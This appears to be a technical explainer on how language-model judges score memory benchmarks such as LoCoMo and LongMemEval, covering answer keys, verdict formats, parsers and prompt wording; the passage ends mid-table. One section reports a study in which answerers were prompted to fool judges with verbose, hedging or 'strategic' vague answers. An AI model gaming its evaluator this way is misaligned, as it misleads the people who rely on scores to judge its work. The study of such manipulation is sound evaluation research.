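# Language model judges in memory benchmarks: how they are built and how far their scores can be trusted

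## What does a judge model do in a memory benchmark?

A memory benchmark tests whether an AI system can answer questions about a long record of past conversation. Its makers supply the conversation, the questions and an answer key, which lists a gold answer for each question, the one they recorded as correct. Language models rarely reproduce a gold answer word for word, so most memory benchmarks today use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. The headline result is usually the judged accuracy, which is the share of answers the judge marks correct.

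Memory benchmarks exist because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once and, on its own, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers therefore add a memory system, software that stores the history and retrieves parts of it when a question is asked. A language model called the answerer reads the retrieved text and writes the answer. The judge is used only after the answer is written.

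### One question from start to finish

The LoCoMo benchmark contains the question "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?", with the gold answer "7 May 2023". Both appear in the sample item in EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, a documentation page for a tool that runs benchmarks. Caroline and her friend Melanie are invented characters who chat over many dated sessions. In a session that starts at 1:56 pm on 8 May 2023, Caroline mentions that she went to a support group "yesterday". The answer key cites only that message as evidence, so the system has to work out the date by subtracting a day from the session's timestamp.

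The next step depends on the memory system. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes in the conversation two messages at a time. A language model picks out facts worth keeping, and the system looks up the ten most similar stored memories for each. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or changes nothing. When the question about Caroline arrives, the system retrieves the memories that best match it, with their timestamps, and passes them to the answerer. The answerer is instructed to turn phrases like "last year" into actual dates and to keep the answer under five or six words. A correct answer here would be "7 May 2023".

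The judge then receives the question, the gold answer and the answerer's text, but not the conversation or the retrieved memories. It writes a one-sentence reason and a label, CORRECT or WRONG.

A WRONG label does not show which stage failed. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work before the judge into indexing (storing the history), retrieval and reading, and errors can enter at each stage. Chhikara and colleagues found an indexing failure when they tested ChatGPT's memory feature. Most of the memories it generated had no timestamps, although they had prompted it to include them. Without a timestamp, a word like "yesterday" can't be matched to a date, and the feature's judged accuracy on questions about time was about 22%. Wu and colleagues isolated the reading stage by giving GPT-4o only the sessions that held the evidence, so that retrieval could not fail. The model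 scored 87% when it answered directly and 92% when it first took notes on each session.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark built from conversations between pairs of language model agents. Each agent had a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators edited the conversations for consistency. The version in common use has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. Its conversations average about 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Chhikara and colleagues. Some descriptions give the figures for an earlier version, which had 50 shorter conversations and 7,512 questions.

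LoCoMo's questions come in five types:

- Single-hop questions need one passage of the conversation.
- Multi-hop questions combine facts from several sessions.
- Temporal questions, like the one about Caroline, turn on dates and order.
- Open-domain questions also need common sense or knowledge of the world.
- Adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation, and the right response is to decline.

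Chhikara and colleagues dropped LoCoMo's adversarial questions because there were no gold answers to grade against. Other papers also leave them out. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), for example, reports its main results on the remaining 1,540 questions. A "LoCoMo score" calculated this way omits more than a fifth of the benchmark, including all the questions written to catch a system that makes things up.

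LongMemEval has fewer questions than LoCoMo but much more text. Wu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about chats between a user and an AI assistant. Language models proposed candidate questions, and human experts kept about one in twenty, rewriting most of those. The evidence for a question is in up to six sessions, placed among unrelated ones. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long, and a harder setting uses about 1.5 million. Every question has its own history, whereas LoCoMo asks an average of about 200 questions about each conversation, so all of LoCoMo's questions are about only ten pairs of speakers.

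Wu and colleagues give an example of each of their seven question types, and the gold answers vary a good deal:

| Question type | What the user asks | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | How long the commute to work is | 45 minutes each way |
| Single-session, assistant | Which romantic restaurant in Rome the assistant had suggested | Roscioli |
| Single-session, preference | Which accessories would suit the user's camera gear | A rubric: the user would prefer Sony-compatible items |
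| Multi-session | How many musical instruments the user owns | 4 |
| Knowledge update | Where the latest family trip went | Paris (an earlier trip went to Hawaii) |
| Temporal reasoning | How long since the last museum visit with a friend | 5 months |
| Abstention | How many fish are in the 30-gallon tank | The user never mentioned such a tank |

A simple text match might be enough to grade a short answer like "Roscioli", but it cannot grade a list of camera accessories against a description of what the user would like, or recognize the many ways to say that nobody mentioned a tank. Wu and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a judge from the start, with a separate prompt for each type of problem, and reported more than 97% agreement with human experts.

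### Why word overlap fails

Before judges, researchers mostly scored such answers by counting shared words. The usual measure is token-overlap F1. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the gold answer. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gold answer "7 May 2023" has three words. An answerer might reply "She went on 7 May 2023 with her sister", which has nine. All three gold words are there, so recall is 1, but precision is only 3/9, and F1 comes to 0.50. The reply "8 May 2023" gets two words out of three on both counts and scores 0.67. The wrong date beats the right one. Two more invented replies show how far this can go:

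| Reply | Right date? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She went on 7 May 2023 with her sister | Yes | 3/9 | 3/3 | 0.50 |
| One day before 8 May 2023 | Yes | 2/6 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 8 May 2023 | No | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Not 7 May 2023 | No | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |

Any F1 threshold low enough to accept the two right replies here also accepts both wrong ones. This happens because F1 gives every word the same weight, while the truth of the answer depends on one or two of them. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of "Alice was born in March" and "Alice is born in July", which share three of their five words and so score 0.60.

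*Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a survey of memory systems by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), sorts these failures into four patterns. A correct answer can lose points for extra words or different phrasing, or for using a synonym or another format for the same fact. A wrong answer can still score well if it differs from the correct one only by a negating word, or only by a wrong name or number.

Asking for short answers reduces the problem. EvalScope's sample prompt asks for a short phrase, in exact words from the conversation where possible, and a model that follows it will not mention the sister. But the score then depends partly on how briefly the answering model writes, which has little to do with memory.

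The choice of measure can change which system looks better. On LoCoMo's temporal questions, Chhikara and colleagues reported an F1 of 42.0 for the memory system Zep and 35.4 for their own re-run of another system, A-Mem, but their judge scored the two almost equally, at 49.3 and 49.9. Jiang and colleagues compared six systems on LoCoMo and found that A-Mem ranked fifth by F1, behind SimpleMem, but fourth by the judge. A-Mem had an F1 of 0.12 and judge scores of about 0.5, while SimpleMem scored just under 0.3 on both measures. The same three systems took the top places by either measure. This comparison is good evidence that F1 and the judge measure different things, but it has no human grades to show which is more accurate. The evidence that the judge is more accurate comes more from examples like the support group date, where the correct reply is obvious.

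### LoCoMo's judge came later

Many recent papers report a judged score on LoCoMo, but the benchmark did not come with a judge. Maharana and colleagues reported their question-answering results as F1, and EvalScope describes LoCoMo's own scoring as rule-based, using F1 plus a check for refusals on the adversarial questions.

Builders of memory systems added the judge. Chhikara and colleagues introduced theirs in the 2025 Mem0 paper to complement F1 and BLEU-1, which both measure word overlap. In their results table, the results carried over from earlier work on LoCoMo have no judge scores, and they had to re-run A-Mem to get judge scores for it.

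Chhikara and colleagues adapted Mem0's judge prompt from *MemGPT* (2023), by Packer and colleagues, who had written it for a different memory task, not for LoCoMo. In that task, one user asks another about something from an earlier chat, such as a souvenir from Hawaii. The Mem0 version kept the instruction to grade generously and added guidance on dates. *Memory-R1* (2025) adapts its prompts from both MemGPT and Mem0, and *MGMem* (2026) still uses the Mem0 wording almost unchanged.

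LoCoMo has no official judge, so each team picks a judge model, a prompt and a number of runs. Chhikara and colleagues averaged ten runs per system. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) averages three runs of a judge based on the small model GPT-4o mini, with prompts from Nemori, another memory project. Two papers can therefore report accuracy on LoCoMo after grading answers by different standards.

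### False accepts and false rejects

A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict can make two kinds of error. If the correct answer is 7 May 2023, marking "8 May 2023" correct is a false accept, and marking "One day before 8 May 2023" wrong is a false reject. The false accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct, and the false reject rate is the share of right answers that it marks wrong.

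The false reject rate is a share of the right answers and the false accept rate is a share of the wrong ones, so the same judge can shift two systems' scores by different amounts. Suppose a judge has a false reject rate of 5% and a false accept rate of 20%, and one memory system gets 60 of 100 questions right while another gets 80. For the weaker system, the judge rejects 3 of the 60 right answers and accepts 8 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives a judged accuracy of 65%. For the stronger system, it rejects 4 right answers and accepts 4 wrong ones, so the judged accuracy stays at 80%. The measured gap between the systems is therefore 15 points, when the true gap is 20.

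Repeating the evaluation does not expose errors of this sort. The overall scores that Chhikara and colleagues report vary little over ten runs (Mem0's is 66.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.15), which shows that random variation is small. But a judge that accepted "8 May 2023" every time would also produce steady scores. To find the two error rates, someone has to establish independently which answers are right, usually by reading them.

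### Judging with and without a gold answer

The judges in LoCoMo and LongMemEval check an answer against a reference written by the benchmark's makers. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" also covers a different task, in which a language model rates how good a response is, or picks the better of two, without a gold answer.

In Caroline's case, a judge might have to choose the better of two replies, "7 May 2023" and "She went on 8 May 2023 and found the evening very moving". Without the gold answer or the conversation, it can't check the date and may well choose the fuller, warmer reply. With the gold answer, it only has to check whether the date in a reply matches the date in that answer.

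Most research on judge bias studies judges that rate answers or choose between them, so its findings do not automatically apply to memory benchmarks. A judge's preference for long or fluent text is less likely to affect the score when the gold answer is a date. Other errors matter more, such as accepting a wrong answer because it is close to the gold one.

Papers do not always distinguish between rating an answer's quality and checking it against a gold answer. Chhikara and colleagues describe their judge as assessing relevance, completeness and contextual appropriateness alongside factual accuracy, which sounds like a quality rating. But the prompt in their appendix instructs the judge to give a single label based on a comparison with the gold answer. LongMemEval's preference questions fall somewhere in between, because the judge has a rubric but must still decide, for example, whether a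 page of camera advice fits what a Sony owner would want.

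## What form should the judge's verdict take?

A judge writes text, and a script turns that text into a score. Many memory benchmarks use a two-way verdict, which suits a gold answer that states a single fact, such as the date of Caroline's support group, but suits other questions less well. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) discusses a LoCoMo question about which of James's family members visited him in the last year. The gold answer is "Mother and sister". An answerer that replies only "his mother" is half right, and its credit depends partly on which verdicts the judge can choose from.

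### The formats in use

In LongMemEval, the judge answers yes or no. In Mem0 and the projects that reuse its prompt, the judge writes CORRECT or WRONG inside JSON, a text format of named fields that software can read easily. A complete verdict looks like `{"label": "CORRECT"}`. In either format, the judge has to mark the answer "his mother" as right or wrong, with no option in between.

In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini label each LongMemEval answer "correct", "partially_correct", "incorrect" or "insufficient", the last for replies too vague or evasive to check. Only "correct" earns a point, so "his mother" would be partially correct and score zero. Cai and colleagues chose this format because they had seen two-way judges accept vague or incomplete answers that overlapped with the gold answer.

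That is plausible, since a judge with only two options may mark a half-right answer correct. But Cai and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed, and their prompt also contains rules about incomplete and contradictory answers. Those rules might lower scores even with two labels. The extra labels still help find faults, because a memory system with many "insufficient" answers probably has a different problem from one with many "incorrect" answers.

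Other judges give grades. BEAM, a memory benchmark with conversations of 100,000 tokens or more, has a list of criteria for each question, and the judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running many benchmarks on the same memory systems, includes a test in which an agent with access to stored personal information writes a message to someone else. The judge rates the message's helpfulness from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 ("Good") or higher counts as helpful.

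| Verdict | Used in | How it becomes a score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | LongMemEval | Share of yes |
| CORRECT or WRONG, in JSON | Mem0 and its successors | Share of CORRECT |
| Correct, partially correct, incorrect or insufficient | Cai and colleagues | Share of correct |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion | BEAM | Average grade, or share of questions averaging at least 0.5 |
| 0 to 3 | Helpfulness test in HEAMS | Share rated 2 or 3 |

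### From verdicts to a percentage

Graded verdicts keep more information, but someone has to decide how to combine them. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports BEAM results both as an average grade and as a pass rate, and the two measures sometimes rank systems differently. Of two memory systems it tests, LightMem has a slightly higher average than E-mem (43.54 against 43.36), but E-mem passes more questions (49% against 47%). This can happen because two answers graded 0.5 each have the same average as one graded 1 and one graded 0, but count as two passes instead of one.

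Two-way verdicts also need a rule for adding up when the judge grades each answer more than once. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, collect three verdicts for every LoCoMo answer and average all of them:

accuracy = 100 × (number of CORRECT verdicts) / (3 × 1,540)

When three verdicts are averaged, an answer judged CORRECT twice and WRONG once adds two thirds of a point to the total. Under a majority vote, it would add a full point.

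We can sometimes infer a step like this from published scores. Fu and colleagues report that their system, SoMem, scored 99.11% on LongMemEval's 56 questions about what the assistant had said. That is 55.5 questions out of 56. A single yes or no per question can't produce a half point, but averaging two verdicts per question could.

### What the Mem0 prompt leaves to the parser

The Mem0 prompt ends with conflicting instructions. The judge should first explain its reasoning in one sentence and then finish with CORRECT or WRONG, but not use both words, because that "will break the evaluation script". According to the last line, however, it should "just return the label" as JSON, with "label" as the key.

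A judge may follow the first instruction and write a sentence and a bare word, or follow the last and write a JSON object with no explanation. Many replies will mix the two, and the parser, the part of the script that extracts the verdict, has to handle all of them. The warning about using both words makes sense if the parser searches the reply for CORRECT or WRONG. A search that ignores capitals would find both words in a harmless explanation such as "The year is wrong, so the answer is not correct."

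Bao and colleagues use this prompt and publish their parser's exact rules. It looks for a JSON object in a code block, then for one anywhere in the reply, and finally tries to read the whole reply as JSON. It removes spaces around the label and converts it to capitals. Only an exact CORRECT scores 1. Here is how those rules treat some invented replies:

| Judge's reply | Score |
|---|---|
| The dates match. `{"label": "CORRECT"}` | 1 |
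| `{"label": "correct"}` | 1 |
| The dates match. CORRECT | 0 |
| `{"label": "CORRECT."}` | 0 |
| `{"verdict": "CORRECT"}` | 0 |
| `{"label": "WRONG"}` | 0 |

The judge approved the answer in five of these six replies, but only two of those five earn the point. The third reply even ends with CORRECT, as the prompt requests.

### Replies the script cannot read

In the LoCoMo evaluation by Bao and colleagues, a zero can mean that the judge wrote WRONG, that the parser could not read the reply, or that the request to the judge failed. The evaluator does not retry the request after a badly formatted reply. The team kept only the ones and zeros, not the judge's text, so nobody can now tell which of the three occurred.

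Bao and colleagues disclose this and report that four runs of their system, RAW-RAG, had 505, 291, 502 and 252 zeros, out of 4,620 verdicts each. Anywhere from none to all of the zeros in each run could be formatting failures, though all is very unlikely, since the judge would never have written a readable WRONG. Even a small number of failures could matter. In the main comparison, with GPT-4.1 mini as the answerer, RAW-RAG leads the next system, EverMemOS, by 0.65 points, or about 30 verdicts. A few dozen unreadable replies in the EverMemOS evaluation could account for the whole lead. Failures in the RAW-RAG evaluation would mean that its real lead is larger.

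Fu and colleagues use the same judge prompt but treat failed requests and invalid labels on LoCoMo as unresolved evaluations, not as wrong answers. This keeps grading failures from being counted as errors by the memory system. SoMem's main LoCoMo score of 88.96% corresponds to 1,370 out of 1,540 questions, so the team does not seem to have dropped unresolved cases from the total, perhaps because every case eventually got a label.

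How a script counts malformed replies can change the score. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and would mark 800 of them correct if every reply were readable, but 30 replies (3%) are malformed. If both verdicts are equally likely to be malformed, 24 of the 30 would have been CORRECT and 6 WRONG, which leaves 776 readable CORRECT labels. Counting the malformed replies as wrong gives a score of 77.6%, while leaving them out gives 776 out of 970, or 80%.

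Leaving them out works here only because the failures are spread evenly:

| Which verdicts are malformed | Counted as wrong | Left out | Asked again until readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 CORRECT, 6 WRONG | 77.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 CORRECT | 77.0% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 30 WRONG | 80.0% | 82.5% | 80.0% |

Asking the judge again gives the right figure in all three rows, provided the second request does not change the verdict. If the failures are evenly spread, counting them as wrong lowers each system's score by 3% of its value, which is 2.7 points for a system at 90% and 1.5 points for one at 50%. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 40 points to 38.8.

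Failure rates that differ between memory systems are a bigger danger. Suppose two systems are both 80% accurate, but one gives long, list-filled answers that cause the judge to return a malformed verdict 3% of the time. If those verdicts count as wrong, that system will score 2.4 points lower. A team that saves the judge's raw replies can check for this afterwards. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a gap of a point or two comes from memory or from formatting.

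### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

Asking for JSON in the prompt makes JSON likely but does not guarantee it. A language model generates text one token at a time from many possible next tokens, and an instruction only changes their probabilities. The judge can still add a sentence outside the JSON, omit a quotation mark or use a label the prompt did not define.

To enforce a format, the developer supplies a schema that lists the fields, their types and sometimes the permitted values. As the judge generates its verdict, the software blocks any token that would break the schema. If the schema permits only CORRECT and WRONG as labels, the judge cannot write "CORRECT." with a full stop. Some services also have a weaker setting that guarantees valid JSON but not particular fields, so the judge could still return `{"verdict": "CORRECT"}` when the parser expects "label".

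Bao and colleagues set no such constraint for their LoCoMo judge, but they request a JSON object from a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which decides whether the retrieved text contains enough evidence to answer a question.

A schema would remove most of the parsing failures in the earlier table. It would not prevent timeouts, and a reply that reaches its length limit can still end before the JSON is complete. Valid JSON can also contain contradictory fields. Cai and colleagues' judge returns both a four-way verdict and a true-or-false field called "is_correct". The prompt specifies how the two should correspond, but a basic schema would accept "partially_correct" together with "true". The final score would then depend on which field the script reads.

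A schema also leaves open whether the verdict is right. A judge that wrongly accepts "8 May 2023" can do so in perfect JSON.

### Instructions that come from a shared library

A published judge prompt may not be the whole prompt the judge receives. In HEAMS, Goel and colleagues grade LongMemEval answers with yes-or-no prompts, but they send them through a general-purpose judge from tinyagent, a Mozilla.ai software library that adds its own material.

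The judge first receives a system instruction, which sets its general role. The instruction describes the judge as an expert evaluator of agent performance and includes the line "If unsure, err on the side of being more critical rather than lenient". The LongMemEval prompt follows as "context", and the library then adds a separate evaluation question, "Is the model response correct?" An enforced schema limits the reply to two fields, a true-or-false "passed" and a text "reasoning".

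The prompt instructs the judge to answer only yes or no, but the schema makes that impossible. The judge also receives a general instruction to be critical when in doubt, which could make it more likely to reject borderline answers. Someone who copied only the LongMemEval prompt from the HEAMS appendix would miss both the general instruction and the schema. Goel and colleagues note that an exact replication needs the same library and schema definitions as well as the prompts. They give the library version, 0.1.1, and print the hidden instruction in full.

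HEAMS sets the judge's temperature to 0 for LoCoMo, BEAM and several other benchmarks, which makes the judge's replies less random. It sets no temperature for LongMemEval, so the service's default applies.

It is hard to say how much any of this changes the LongMemEval score. HEAMS uses GPT-4o mini as the judge, while the benchmark's makers used GPT-4o, and it has its own answerer and memory setup. A difference from a published score could come from any of these. Goel and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published leaderboards.

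### Explanation first or verdict first

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it first. An explanation written after the verdict may still help a person check the judge's work.

Some judges in these projects give the explanation before the verdict, and others give it after. The Mem0 prompt puts the explanation first, although a judge that follows the prompt's last line may skip it. Cai and colleagues list the reason after the verdict. HEAMS puts the reasoning first in its own LoCoMo judge but the score first in its BEAM judge. The order matters less for models that generate hidden reasoning before they reply, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the judges in most of this work, do not do that.

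Having the judge explain before it gives a verdict can help with questions that need a calculation. If the gold answer is "7 May 2023" and the answer being judged is "One day before 8 May 2023", the judge can work out the date before it commits to a label. However, the explanation may reach the length limit before the judge gives its verdict. If the verdict comes first in a plain-text output, the limit cuts off only the explanation. In JSON, a cut in either order can leave an object that the parser cannot read.

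Published benchmark scores cannot show which order is more accurate, because the judges also differ in model and prompt wording. A fair test would have the same judge grade the same answers twice, with only the order changed, and compare both sets of verdicts with human ones. The same design could be used to test enforced schemas.

### Does a continuous scale make a judge easier to fool?

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) compared two-way verdicts with a continuous scale. Its questions come from two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but its judges are given a gold answer, as they are in memory benchmarks. The team removed the multiple-choice options and dropped questions that made no sense without them, which left 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond.

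Two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, served as answerers. They gave a plain answer of three or four sentences to each question, and then three manipulated ones:

- **Verbose:** the answer runs to 10 to 15 sentences.
- **Forward:** the answerer sees the options, puts the most correct one near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and presents them as equally valid.
- **Strategic:** the answerer stays vague and may offer several answers if it is unsure. Its instructions put fooling the judge ahead of accuracy.

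The example in the strategic prompt says that the capital of Spain "is said to be Madrid" and then brings in Barcelona.

Both answerers also served as judges, alongside Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. Judges returned 0 or 1 in one condition and a number from 0 to 1, rounded to one decimal place, in the other. Neither prompt asked for an explanation, but Qwen3-4B often wrote one, so the team allowed replies of up to 200 tokens to avoid cutting off the score.

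Khatore and colleagues conclude that the manipulations generally fail. They report that plain answers scored higher on average than manipulated ones in every experiment except those with Gemma-2-2B as the judge on GPQA Diamond. But in their detailed results for strategic answers on GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B's strategic answers scored slightly higher on the continuous scale than its plain ones in seven of eight comparisons, including all six with judges other than Gemma. No increase in those detailed results exceeds 0.3 standard deviations.

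The attack success rate, the share of questions on which a manipulation worked, is much higher on the continuous scale than with two-way verdicts. For strategic answers on GPQA Diamond, it ranges from 0 to 0.094 with two-way verdicts and from 0.130 to 0.489 on the continuous scale. When GPT-4.1 mini judged its own answers to the 106 non-mathematical questions, the rate was 0.038 with two-way verdicts and 0.349 on the continuous scale. Qwen2.5-7B happened to have the same two rates when judging its own answers.

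These rates measure different things. With two-way verdicts, a manipulation succeeds only if it turns a 0 into a 1. On the continuous scale, any increase counts, so a move from 0.2 to 0.3 is a success even though both scores mean the answer is mostly wrong. In the GPT-4.1 mini case, 4 answers went from rejected to accepted, while 37 gained at least a tenth of a point. Yet the average continuous score was slightly lower for the strategic answers than for the plain ones, because the success rate ignores answers whose scores fell. The scores of two honest answers to the same question would probably also differ by a tenth fairly often.

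A fairer comparison would choose a pass mark on the continuous scale, say 0.5, and count the answers that cross it. It would also need human verdicts, because a strategic answer may be less accurate than the plain one and deserve a lower score, or it may happen to contain the correct answer, in which case a higher score is not a false accept.

The attack success rate can also mislead about the quality of the judges. Gemma-2-2B gave far higher scores than the other judges on GPQA Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. Such a judge rejects few answers, so there are few rejections for a manipulation to reverse, and the attack success rate can be low even though the judge is poor.

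The study gives some support to two-way verdicts, but less than a comparison of 0.038 with 0.349 suggests. They also have a simpler advantage when a memory benchmark's gold answer is a single date or name, because it is unclear what a score of 0.6 would mean for "8 May 2023" when the right date is 7 May. Partial credit makes more sense for a list such as "Mother and sister", where it would mean that the answerer named one of the two people.

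## How does the wording of the judge prompt set the standard?

If a judge can only mark answers correct or incorrect, it must give one of those verdicts to "his mother" when the gold answer is "Mother and sister". The judge prompt can include a rule for such incomplete answers. Without one, the verdict depends on how the judge model interprets "correct". The LongMemEval and Mem0 prompts have different rules, so the same answer can earn a point under one but not the other.

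### LongMemEval's rules by question type

Wu and colleagues wrote separate prompts so that the judge would treat borderline answers as an expert grader would. Their basic prompt covers most questions about a single session and questions that combine several sessions. The judge should answer yes if the response contains the correct answer, is equivalent to it, or includes all the intermediate steps needed to reach it. The judge should answer no if the response has only part of the required information, so "his mother" fails.

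The clause about intermediate steps helps an answerer that gives the steps but doesn't state the result. If asked how many musical instruments the user owns, it might list a piano, two guitars and a drum set without adding them up to 4. Under the clause, the judge should mark that list correct. It is less clear how the judge should mark an answer that lists all four and then gives the total as five.

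The other prompts change the basic rule:

- On temporal questions, the judge should forgive an error of one in a count of days, weeks or months, such as 19 days when the answer is 18.
- On knowledge-update questions, the response may mention an outdated fact as long as it gives the updated one as its answer. "You went to Hawaii last month, but your latest trip was to Paris" passes.
- On preference questions, the response doesn't have to cover the whole rubric. It passes if it recalls the user's personal information and uses it correctly.
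- On abstention questions, the judge decides only whether the response recognizes that the question has no answer.

The off-by-one rule is reasonable for days, because the number of days between two dates depends on whether you count the first one. But it also applies to larger units. If the last museum visit was 5 months ago, "6 months" passes even though it is 20% too long. The rule covers counts, not calendar dates, so a judge shouldn't accept "8 May 2023" when the right date is 7 May, though it might. About 27% of LongMemEval's questions are temporal, but the rule matters only for those that ask for a count.

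The knowledge-update prompt's opening rule is to answer yes if the response contains the correct answer. Under that rule, "You've taken family trips to Hawaii and Paris" passes when the gold answer is Paris, even though it doesn't show which trip was the latest.

### What "generous" means in the Mem0 prompt

The Mem0 prompt has the same instructions for every question. Under these instructions, the judge should be "generous" and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". For questions about time, the answer must refer to the same date or time period as the gold answer, but it can use a different format or a relative phrase like "last Tuesday".

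Read literally, the topic rule is very loose. "His mother" touches on the topic of which relatives visited James, but so does "his brother", which is wrong. A capable judge model probably won't accept "his brother", but the rule allows it.

The rule was clearer in the original *MemGPT* prompt, which follows it with sample replies to the question about the souvenir from Hawaii. The gold answer is "A shell necklace". "That cute necklace" is CORRECT, while "Oh yeah, that was so fun!" is WRONG, even though it is plainly about the trip. The examples show that "topic" means the necklace, not Hawaii in general. Chhikara and colleagues left out the sample replies when they adapted the prompt, so the Mem0 version doesn't show how close an answer must come to the gold answer.

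### Sample answers under three prompts

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), which introduces the memory system DeMem, has a stricter judge prompt. The judge gives 1 if the response means the same as the gold answer, even if it paraphrases or has "harmless omissions". It gives 0 if the response has the wrong person, event or time, leaves out something essential, or is "too vague" to count as a match. For questions about time, the judge should also check that the response refers to the same occurrence of the event.

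Here is how three replies would fare if a judge followed each prompt closely:

| Reply | Gold answer | LongMemEval | Mem0 | DeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His mother | Mother and sister | No: only part of the answer | CORRECT: same topic | 0: essential information missing |
| In early May 2023 | 7 May 2023 | No: exact date missing | Probably CORRECT: same time period | 0: too vague |
| 6 months | 5 months | Yes: off by one | Unclear: right topic, wrong length of time | 0: wrong time |

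The verdicts in the table come from reading the prompts' rules, and only a test with deliberately wrong answers can show whether a real judge follows those rules. Still, the table shows that the prompts don't fall neatly on a scale from lenient to strict. LongMemEval's prompt is stricter than Mem0's on the first two replies and more lenient than DeMem's on the third.

Answers that add wrong information to the correct answer are another problem. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) discusses a LoCoMo question about which of Deborah's family and friends have died. The complete answer is her father, her mother and her friend Karlie, but ordinary retrieval also returns a memory about the mother of someone called Anna. If the answerer names all four people, the response still contains the correct answer, so it passes LongMemEval's basic rule, and it is certainly on topic for Mem0. The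 DeMem prompt tells the judge to reject a wrong entity, but the judge would still have to decide whether one wrong name is enough to fail an answer with three right ones.

Whether the judge prompt has a rule against extra items matters more when the answerer's prompt encourages long lists. Feng and Fan's answer prompt for LoCoMo, taken from Mem0's implementation, includes the instruction "More items is better than fewer when there is supporting evidence". If the judge has no such rule, leaving out a doubtful item does little to raise the answerer's score.

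### Scoring a refusal

An answerer that says it doesn't know should get no credit if the question has an answer. Some prompts make this explicit. One of the WRONG examples in *MemGPT* is an apology for not remembering. The judge in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations, must give 0 to an answer that "only says it is not answerable". The Mem0 prompt lost its rule on refusals along with the sample replies. A reply such as "There is no record of when Caroline went to the support group" stays on the topic, although the prompt's guidance on dates should still lead a judge to reject it.

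The judge needs a different instruction for questions that have no answer, because a refusal is then correct. Wu and colleagues made 30 such questions for LongMemEval by giving ordinary questions a false premise. For these, the judge receives an explanation instead of a gold answer. *LycheeMemory V2* prints the abstention prompt in full. Under this prompt, the response can say that the information is incomplete, or that the history has related information but not what the question asks for. For example, "You mentioned a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon tank, but not a 30-gallon one" would pass.

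A plain "I don't know" should also pass, since Wu and colleagues describe it as the desired answer. A system can therefore earn the point without noticing the false premise, because it may give the same reply when its retrieval fails completely.

*MedLoCoMo* scores adversarial questions with a script instead of its judge. The script checks for set phrases that signal a refusal, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it could miss a refusal in unexpected words, or accept a reply that includes one of the phrases and then gives a guess anyway.

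### The 446 questions missing from LoCoMo scores

LoCoMo has 446 adversarial questions and 1,540 others: 841 single-hop, 321 temporal, 282 multi-hop and 96 open-domain. Chhikara and colleagues dropped the adversarial questions because they lack gold answers. *LycheeMemory V2* gives a different reason, that they are not part of the standard setting for comparing memory systems. This is true, but partly because earlier papers had already dropped them.

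Without a gold answer, a judge using the Mem0 prompt has nothing to compare the response with. As in LongMemEval's abstention prompt, the judge could instead receive a note that the conversation doesn't contain the answer and decide whether the response recognizes this.

Without the adversarial questions, every question has an answer, so a guess can only help the score. Some answerer prompts suit this setup because they discourage abstaining. The prompt in Feng and Fan's LoCoMo tests forbids replies such as "not mentioned" or "no record" if any memory contains relevant information. *LycheeMemory V2* uses a milder instruction to abstain only when there is truly no relevant evidence. An instruction like Feng and Fan's could greatly lower scores on adversarial questions.

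Leaving out the adversarial questions could change which system scores higher. Suppose one system gets 80% of the other 1,540 questions right but guesses at all 446 adversarial ones, while another gets 75% right and correctly declines to answer 350 of the adversarial ones. The first leads by five points on the usual score, but over all 1,986 questions it has 1,232 right answers (62%) and the second has 1,505 (76%).

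### Six systems under three prompts

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the choice of prompt changes how memory systems rank. They had GPT-4o mini judge six systems on LoCoMo with three prompts, each from a different memory project:

- The MAGMA prompt has a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with partial credit for incomplete answers.
- The Nemori prompt asks for CORRECT or WRONG. Like the Mem0 prompt, it tells the judge to be generous, and it accepts an answer with the same "meaning or topic" as the gold answer.
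- The SimpleMem prompt asks for 1 or 0 and lists several tolerances. A date can be off by one or two days, "Late October" can stand for 25 October, and a partial answer can be sufficient.

The scores were as follows, with ranks in parentheses:

| System | MAGMA prompt | Nemori prompt | SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.670 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 0.665 (1) |
| Nemori | 0.602 (2) | 0.781 (1) | 0.649 (2) |
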